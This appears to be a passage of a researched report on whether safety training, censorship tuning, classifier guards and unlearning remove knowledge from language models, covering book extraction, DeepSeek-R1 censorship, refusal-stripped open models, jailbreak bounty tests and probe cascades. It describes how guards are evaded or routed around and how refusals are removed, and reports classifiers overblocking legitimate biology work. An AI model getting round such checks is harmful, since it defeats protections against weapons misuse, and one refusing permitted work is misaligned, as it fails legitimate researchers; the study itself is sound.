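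The models reproduced very little of most books. Of the 45 combinations of book and model with a detailed result, 34 yielded 10 per cent or less of the text. Apart from Claude, no model exceeded that for any book in copyright except the first *Harry Potter*. The team had picked the books mainly because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded less. With one further book, *The Duchess War*, no model continued the opening well enough for the test to go on. The same happened, as expected, with a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended.

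GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.9 per cent of *Harry Potter*, but that is nearly 3,200 words. All of them came from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. A more intensive test that used more of the original text recovered more from GPT-4.1, so the refusal had concealed some of what the model had memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they adjusted the procedure for each one and mostly report a single run. Claude's high scores therefore don't show that it memorised more than the others.

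Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, it reproduced 355 words of *A Game of Thrones* in long passages, or about 0.1 per cent of the book. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it produced 789 separate matches of more than 20 words from *A Game of Thrones*. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures and the fine-tuned model had 100 attempts at each excerpt. But anyone who saw only the first result might have concluded that Gemini had barely memorised the book.

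These methods are an impractical way to pirate novels. Extracting the first *Harry Potter* book cost about $120 with Claude, though only about $2.40 with Gemini, and the text contained errors. Cooper and colleagues had already said of their own, cheaper experiments that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The results matter more for what they show about the weights, and for people whose text is not for sale.

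### What the companies have said

According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models keep no copies of their training material, and Google made a similar statement. OpenAI argued that a model consists of numbers. But a model that can write 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* from a summary must hold those words in some form, and courts have disagreed about whether that form is legally a copy.

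Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. The paper doesn't link this to the disclosure, and companies routinely retire old models. When the 90 days ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

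The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Stronger alignment tuning or better filters could make extraction from the newer models harder, but neither would remove the books from the weights.

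## Trained refusals in open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 and political questions

The chatbots that refuse to recite novels mostly run on their makers' computers, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter around them. It is easier to tell with DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, because anyone can download the weights as well as use the model through DeepSeek's app. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both the app and the downloaded model avoid many questions about Chinese politics, such as what happened to the protesters in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

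Chinese law gives companies a reason to build models this way. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and must prevent illegal content by both screening it and retraining their models.

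### The app and the downloaded model

For *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), WIRED tested R1 in DeepSeek's app, on another company's service, and on one of the magazine's computers. The local copy did not answer freely, so a filter in the app could not have done all the censoring. According to TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*, the local copy's reasoning included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution. WIRED concluded that DeepSeek censors the model both in the app and in training.

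Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for both layers in DeepSeek's service for software developers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. Twelve topics produced no answer. The service returned a blank for eight of them and the error message "Content Exists Risk" for the other four. That message almost certainly came from a filter outside the model.

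For another 72 topics, about 11 per cent, R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. Neither result occurred for 20 unrelated topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. The count of 72 is crude, because an evasive answer can repeat a keyword and an honest one can paraphrase it. The omissions may also have come from a filter that DeepSeek placed between the reasoning and the answer, so isolating the effect of the weights requires testing the downloaded model.

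### Ten thousand questions that R1 censors

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models treated as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English. R1 refused outright in under 3 per cent of cases and otherwise gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has been Chinese territory since ancient times.

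The team had selected these questions because of how R1 reacted to them, so they are a poor measure of how often it censors. To measure the rate, the team wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and two-thirds of the questions about the Great Leap Forward, the least censored category.

The original set is more useful for comparing R1 with other models.

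| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's answers | 0.15–0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | 0.13% |
| R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained R1 | 0% |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model. The selection of questions exaggerates the difference between them, but a gap this large suggests that most of R1's refusals came from later tuning and not from missing training data. By contrast, nearly all of the censorship in Alibaba's web version of QwQ-32B must happen outside the weights, because the downloaded version of the same model was much less strict and clearly refused only 13 questions. Naseh and colleagues found that web chatbots generally add a layer of censorship outside the model, but they did not measure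 its size.

The team also tested whether R1 could answer the questions at all, and obtained full answers to 97.86 per cent of them without changing any weights. R1 also summarised and translated sensitive articles, including ones deleted from the Chinese internet, with no sign of censorship. Its refusal training seems to have dealt mainly with direct questions.

### Perplexity's retrained version

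In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer political questions. According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censorship, and trained the model on factual answers to them. Perplexity has not disclosed exactly where those answers came from. eWeek reported that when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

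Perplexity says that it tested *R1 1776* for censorship on more than 1,000 examples, with people and language models as judges, and that the model kept its reasoning ability. Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers in 10,030, which supports the company's account of the censorship testing.

However, R1 1776 is poor evidence about what R1 had already learned, because Perplexity supplied the answers during training. The same flaw can spoil a relearning test. The answers that Naseh and colleagues drew from the unaltered R1 are better evidence, and they also seem to have been more accurate. On a sample of 600 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated R1's recovered answer more factual than R1 1776's in 58 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. For instance, R1 1776 wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in the 1989 protests, which GPT-4.1 marked as false.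 This comparison is limited, because both judges are themselves language models and the retrained model did better in many cases. Even so, fine-tuning a model to discuss a subject can evidently also teach it to make things up.

The retraining was also fragile. Companies often compress a model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. It refused ten groups of topics when compressed to 8 bits per weight, but none of them when uncompressed. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been running the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used the live service but met no refusals, perhaps because they tested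 it after the fix.

Nobody had trained the compressed model to refuse again, so the refusals must have survived Perplexity's fine-tuning in some form, suppressed but not removed. One plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning changed many weights so little that rounding during compression erased the changes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar view, that R1's censorship can be changed but not cleanly removed.

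### Recovering facts without supplying them

A stricter test must recover facts from a model without teaching them to it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Researchers who study concealment usually have to train a model to keep a secret first, and that model may not behave like a real product. Chinese open-weight models already withhold information, much of which is well documented elsewhere.

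The team worked mainly with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They started with 960 candidate questions on 12 topics, selected those the larger model answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the test. They compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good set of answers would contain, taking them from an uncensored OpenAI model and checking them with a Google model. Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times. A fact counted as revealed if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

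The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26 per cent of the facts before fine-tuning and 73 per cent after it. The fine-tuning used examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China, such as an assistant admitting that its previous reply was deceptive. The examples contained none of the missing facts, and the method generally worked better when the censored models themselves had written them, so the facts must already have been in the weights and can't have come from a Western model.

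It is less clear why the fine-tuning worked. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples with no particular emphasis on honesty also made the answers more truthful, but using the same chat questions with replies written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. As with the memorised books, the effect depended on the text used for fine-tuning, not just on further training.

The censored models could also recognise their own false statements, which they could not have done if they had lost the facts. When the researchers showed a model one of its own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether it was accurate, it judged nearly as well as the uncensored OpenAI model.

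The findings extended to larger models, including a May 2025 update of R1. Its answers initially scored below 30 for honesty on a scale from 0 to 100, and two methods that did not change the weights raised the score considerably. No method removed every falsehood. For the remaining 27 per cent of facts, the experiment cannot distinguish those the small Qwen model still withheld from those it never learned.

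### Why alignment tuning leaves knowledge in place

Part of the explanation lies in what alignment tuning asks of a model. In a common form of it, a developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer. The model being tuned is π, which assigns the probability π(*y* | *x*) to each answer, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a number that is high for answers the developer wants, and E stands for its average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's. For a single prompt it is

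KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

summed over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of diverging. Developers include this term because a model that chases reward alone tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The objective therefore pays for better-scoring answers and charges for every other change. It has an exact solution:

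π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is the old one with each answer made more or less likely according to its reward. Suppose that someone asks for the date of a sensitive event, that the developer gives a refusal a reward of 1 and any date a reward of 0, and that β is 0.2.

| Answer | Before tuning | Reward | After tuning |
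|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 81% | 0 | 5.1% |
| Wrong date | 9% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Refusal | 10% | 1 | 94.3% |

The user now nearly always sees a refusal, but the correct date is still nine times as likely as the wrong one, because both answers had the same reward. Halving β raises the refusal rate above 99.9 per cent and leaves that ratio unchanged. If the model had forgotten the date, the two answers would be equally likely, but moving to that state would increase divergence from the original model without increasing the reward.

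This argument isn't conclusive. The objective depends only on the model's answers, so a model could in principle satisfy it after losing some knowledge, and real training only approximates the solution. Developers also teach refusals by fine-tuning on written examples with no KL term, and DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the data behind R1's political answers. Still, neither approach directly rewards forgetting, and a model can learn to refuse with very little training. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small model on them, it gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell. Thirty examples seem far too few to erase what the model had learned about Taiwan.

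*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the insides of models before and after tuning. It finds that tuning hardly moves the places where a model stores facts but changes refusal substantially. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) cites this finding in arguing that dangerous knowledge and toxic language need different unlearning methods because a model represents the two differently.

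Du and colleagues gave a model pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded its internal activity for each. They then ran the false statement again, replaced the activity at one point in the network with the activity recorded for the true one, and measured how far the model's output moved from "false" towards "true". Repeating this at every point gives a map of where the model uses the fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base and instruction-tuned models had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements.

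For refusal, by contrast, the team found that the pattern of activity distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in the base model had little in common with the tuned model's. The tuned model refused every harmless request when the team added its own pattern as it read them, but only 8 per cent when they added the base model's pattern.

These facts were simple, nobody had tried to hide them, and the models were small. Tuning also created some new internal representations of facts alongside the old ones. Locating where a model stores a country's capital is only indirect evidence about its knowledge of Tiananmen Square. Atil and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on abusive language that is a closer parallel. After preference tuning with a method derived from the objective above, the parts of the network that promote toxic text largely remained, and small changes elsewhere steered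 the model's activity around them.

### Withheld facts and one-sided accounts

A model may answer a question about Chinese politics wrongly because it hasn't learned the right answer. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 political questions, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36 per cent of the time, and about 22 per cent of its responses were completely inaccurate. GPT-4o never refused, and the non-Chinese models were completely inaccurate 6 to 10 per cent of the time.

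Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. An account of internet regulation, for example, never mentioned blocked websites. Others contained invented facts, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The model may have been trained to evade the question, but it could equally have been guessing, because censors had removed so much from the Chinese internet that its training data contained little about him.

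Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the models should have done much better in English. They did somewhat better, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models, which shrank on less sensitive topics. Their study is observational, and they don't claim it proves that regulation is the cause.

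One-sided training data has an effect of its own. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on scripted articles. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 of these articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original answered that it is, while a version trained on scripted news denied it and cited the "people's democracy".

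A model trained mostly on false accounts of a subject repeats them even if no developer has tuned it to hide anything, and honesty training may only make it repeat them more openly. A true account can be recovered when the weights contain one, as the Qwen3 models' weights did for most of the facts tested. Otherwise, the model needs different training data. A single model can have both problems, with facts withheld on one subject and never learned on another.

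### Copies with the refusals removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals while keeping most of its abilities. This now happens on a large scale, mostly to refusals unrelated to Chinese politics. A Financial Times investigation of May 2026, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, found altered models that answered questions about biological weapons and malware. The maker of one popular tool said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 such models, with 13 million downloads in total. Both figures are his own, and one person may account for many downloads. Google told the newspaper that removing refusals is a known problem for all open models.

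NPR, which counted differently, reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News, that one common method had been used to alter more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts probably overlap, so they should not be added together. Neither shows how many people use the models, or for what. NPR found legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of attacks, as well as anecdotes of criminal and extremist interest.

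### The case for trained refusals

Trained refusals work fairly well for people who use a model without modifying it. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 per cent of a sample of harmful requests. The instruction-tuned version refused 98 per cent of them and none of the harmless requests. The harmful requests were worded plainly, which is how most people ask. NPR notes that clever wording can get past the refusals of popular chatbots, and that some users complain of refusals to innocent questions.

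A trained refusal can also depend on context, which a list of banned words can't. The same fact about a poison may be appropriate for a student of toxicology but not for someone who has just described a grudge. To tell these cases apart, a model must have learned something about poisons. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to detect that someone was using it for harm.

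Developers can also correct a model that refuses too much by fine-tuning it further, whereas knowledge left out of pretraining is expensive to put back. Perplexity changed R1's behaviour on some 300 topics within about a month of the model's release, without DeepSeek's help. Open weights also let other people remove refusals that protect against real harm.

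## Classifier guards around hosted models

A developer that hosts a model can screen both requests and answers, so it doesn't have to rely only on training the model to refuse. People can often get around trained refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic has built classifier guards for its Claude models, mainly to stop them from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has published detailed tests of these guards.

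In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many separate steps, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

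Anthropic starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution, that names the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block content such as how to purify restricted chemicals and allow content such as school chemistry and common medicines. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account for the public, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the rules on what to allow, the classifiers would refuse many more harmless requests.

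A language model with no refusal training then writes requests that cover the whole list, along with answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the team uses software to translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also adds ordinary harmless text.

Finally, the team fine-tunes language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer. Both were trained on many languages and styles, so they could recognise a forbidden procedure in wording that no one had stored.

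### Scoring an answer as it appears

Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a guard that waited for the end would cause a long delay. The output classifier instead gives a new score after every token. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After *t* tokens the classifier estimates

*p*ₜ = Pr(*y* = 1 | the first *t* tokens),

and the system stops the answer as soon as *p*ₜ exceeds a threshold. Training penalises the difference between this estimate and the true label at every token, which encourages early detection.

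Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier scores four successive tokens at 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.64. The system stops at the fourth token. With a threshold of 0.3 it would have stopped one token earlier, but it would also cut off a larger number of harmless answers that begin similarly.

A guard also depends on the software around the classifier. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answer and a software fault had then let up to 128 more tokens through.

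### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an automated grader accepted an answer if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten, although nine succeeded on more than six.

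The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a version to block chemical weapons content, which needed less computing and had a longer list of permitted content, and tested it on machine-written jailbreak attempts. Claude alone blocked 14 per cent of them, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95 per cent. The classifiers also increased refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the computing required by 23.7 per cent.

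In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

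### Reading the model's activations

An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful as a reply to a particular request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This halved the rate of serious successful attacks but increased the computation the guard needs by 50 per cent.

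To reduce the cost, they used a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's own activations. These are the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

score at token *t* = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*).

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The team smooths the sums over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

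The probe scores each token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two answers may share a harmless opening before one of them becomes dangerous, and ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, which lets it score the opening as harmless.

The guarded model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

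On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

### What a cascade costs

A cascade checks everything with a cheap classifier and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, then

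average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model used about a third as much compute as the larger and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. In the final system, a probe replaced the smaller model and passed on about 5.5 per cent. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, 1,000 exchanges use the following amounts.

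| Arrangement | First check | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier reads everything | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Smaller classifier, then larger | 333 | 100 | 433 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | about 0 | 55 | about 55 |

In a cascade of two language models, the smaller one accounts for 77 per cent of the computation because it has to process everything. Replacing it with a probe cuts the cascade's computation to about an eighth. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole guard would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

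Running the second classifier only on what the first check flags saves computing time, but attacks that the first check misses never reach the second. If the first check flags 95 per cent of attacks and the second catches 90 per cent of those, the system catches 85.5 per cent. Developers therefore make the first check oversensitive. Its false alarms use some computing time, but they lead to refusals only if the second classifier also flags them.

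### Tests of the newer version

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by having paid attackers try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious successes | Attempts | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
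| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 successful attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, as did one of the two on the exchange classifier. None of the paid attackers managed this against either cascade. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and substantial effort.

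Attackers had one serious success against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but that is too little data to show how much safer the system is. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious successes on average. If attempts are independent, one or none would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The team also changed the questions and payments between some tests. The evidence that the final system uses less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

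### Google's monitors for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for guarding against cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect malicious requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes read only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's guard also reads the answer. Malicious requests are hard to detect in this area because a security engineer and a criminal may ask almost the same question about the same flaw.

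Probes trained on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts, because harmless text dominated the average. The team's preferred probe, which averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3 per cent.

In Google's cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to a Gemini model. The cascade had a slightly lower error rate than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error estimates are imprecise. The preferred probe by itself missed 2.4 per cent of attacks that used published jailbreaks and 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had reworded. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the guard. Google still uses probes in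 its live Gemini products, where they can stop some misuse at very little cost.

### Guards in use in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers that route certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

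Before the launch, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). According to Anthropic, US and UK government testers had found several weaknesses in earlier guards, including a universal jailbreak that led the company to rethink the design.

A researcher later claimed to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model and that the rest contained only public information. The company also said a review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past the classifiers to obtain genuinely dangerous material.

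*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional check in which Claude rates each conversation for harm just after replying. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The rating comes too late to stop the answer, but since June the check has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

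A user whose request is blocked can still try another model. In May 2026 a classifier refused to let Claude help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. The request had come through another company's platform. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to models with looser safeguards. In another case, classifiers kept a bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models. The researcher used weaker models for several weeks, and Anthropic estimated that these provided only limited help.

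A guard can also be switched off by mistake. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people who tested and rated Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had disabled blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from its own teams or from deliberate attack exercises.

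### The cost to legitimate users

A guard's refusal rate can be low on average but high in one field. If one request in a hundred concerns biology or chemistry, and all of the guard's refusals fall on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent means a rate of 5 per cent for people who work in those fields.

Fable 5's safeguards were an extreme case, blocking almost every question about biology at launch, though by Anthropic's figures they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Anthropic chose to accept this overblocking rather than delay the model for weeks or months to refine the classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users had their work interrupted when harmless requests triggered the safeguards.

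In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, used the new rules to generate training data and retrained the classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development.

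Anthropic's newer cybersecurity safeguards block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that reduction comes from a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone.

### Whether a guard can be enough

An imperfect guard may be enough to stop an attacker who needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This estimate is optimistic for the defender, because the steps may not be independent and the attacker may find missing details elsewhere. The argument also fails for a home address or a password, where one answer is enough.

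Evading a guard can make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, but 32 and 49 per cent when Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of evasion. The difference between those two scores suggests that an attacker could find a method that reduces performance less.

Hosting also lets the developer retrain a classifier without changing the main model, and every user gets the new version at once. The developer can relax the guard for people it has checked. Anthropic says in a summary of its safeguards that it examines such users' organisations and their information security. Removing the knowledge from the model would deny it to a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, unless the developer trained separate models or confined the knowledge to removable modules. The developer can also withdraw a hosted model altogether. Days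 after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both because of a US government directive, and it later restored Fable 5.

These guards work only while the developer controls the weights. Mythos 5 is direct evidence that the knowledge remains in the model behind Fable 5's guard, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that refusals and classifiers do not change what the underlying model knows. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any classifier, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The thief could ignore the probe just as easily, because its score affects an answer only if the surrounding software uses it.

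## Making a model forget Harry Potter, and asking it differently

Guards and filters leave a model's weights unchanged. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two Microsoft researchers, tried to change the weights of Llama 2 7B, a chat model published by Meta, so that it would no longer know the Harry Potter novels. The unlearning took one or two hours of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining.

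### Finding a generic next word

Gradient ascent, which makes each word of the unwanted text less probable, works badly on a novel because most of the words have little to do with the plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". And if the model knows that Harry Potter's best friends are Ron and Hermione, penalising "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

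Eldan and Russinovich wanted to replace each such word with whatever a model that had never seen the books would have predicted. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions. They first trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the novels and on machine-written discussions of them. This reinforced model tends to produce Harry Potter references even without a cue. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. If the extra training makes a word more likely, the word probably comes from the books.

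A language model's next-token probabilities come from raw scores called logits. The method compares these scores from the two models:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each *v* lists one score per token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The number α sets the size of the penalty, and the researchers used 5. If the extra training raised a token's score, five times that gain is subtracted from its original score, while every other token keeps its original score. The token with the highest result becomes the new training target.

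With invented scores for three candidates, the sentence "Harry went back to class, where he saw" might give the following.

| Next word | Baseline | Reinforced | Gain after ReLU | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| his | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Sarah | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

The new target is "his". Without ReLU, "his" would have scored 9.5, only because the extra training made it less likely. The formula fails if the original model already gives "Ron" such a high score that the extra training hardly changes it. With a gain of just 0.2, "Ron" would still score 8.0 and remain the target.

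To deal with such cases, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the books, each with an ordinary substitute. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They put the substitutes into the text and ran the original Llama 2 on the result. In the full method, the scores from this run replace v_baseline.

Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on the original text with the generic words as targets. In one passage about Ron and Hermione, the model learned to predict "Jack" where the book has "Harry". They wanted to break the links between things in the books, such as Harry Potter and magic, without deleting the names.

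### The original test

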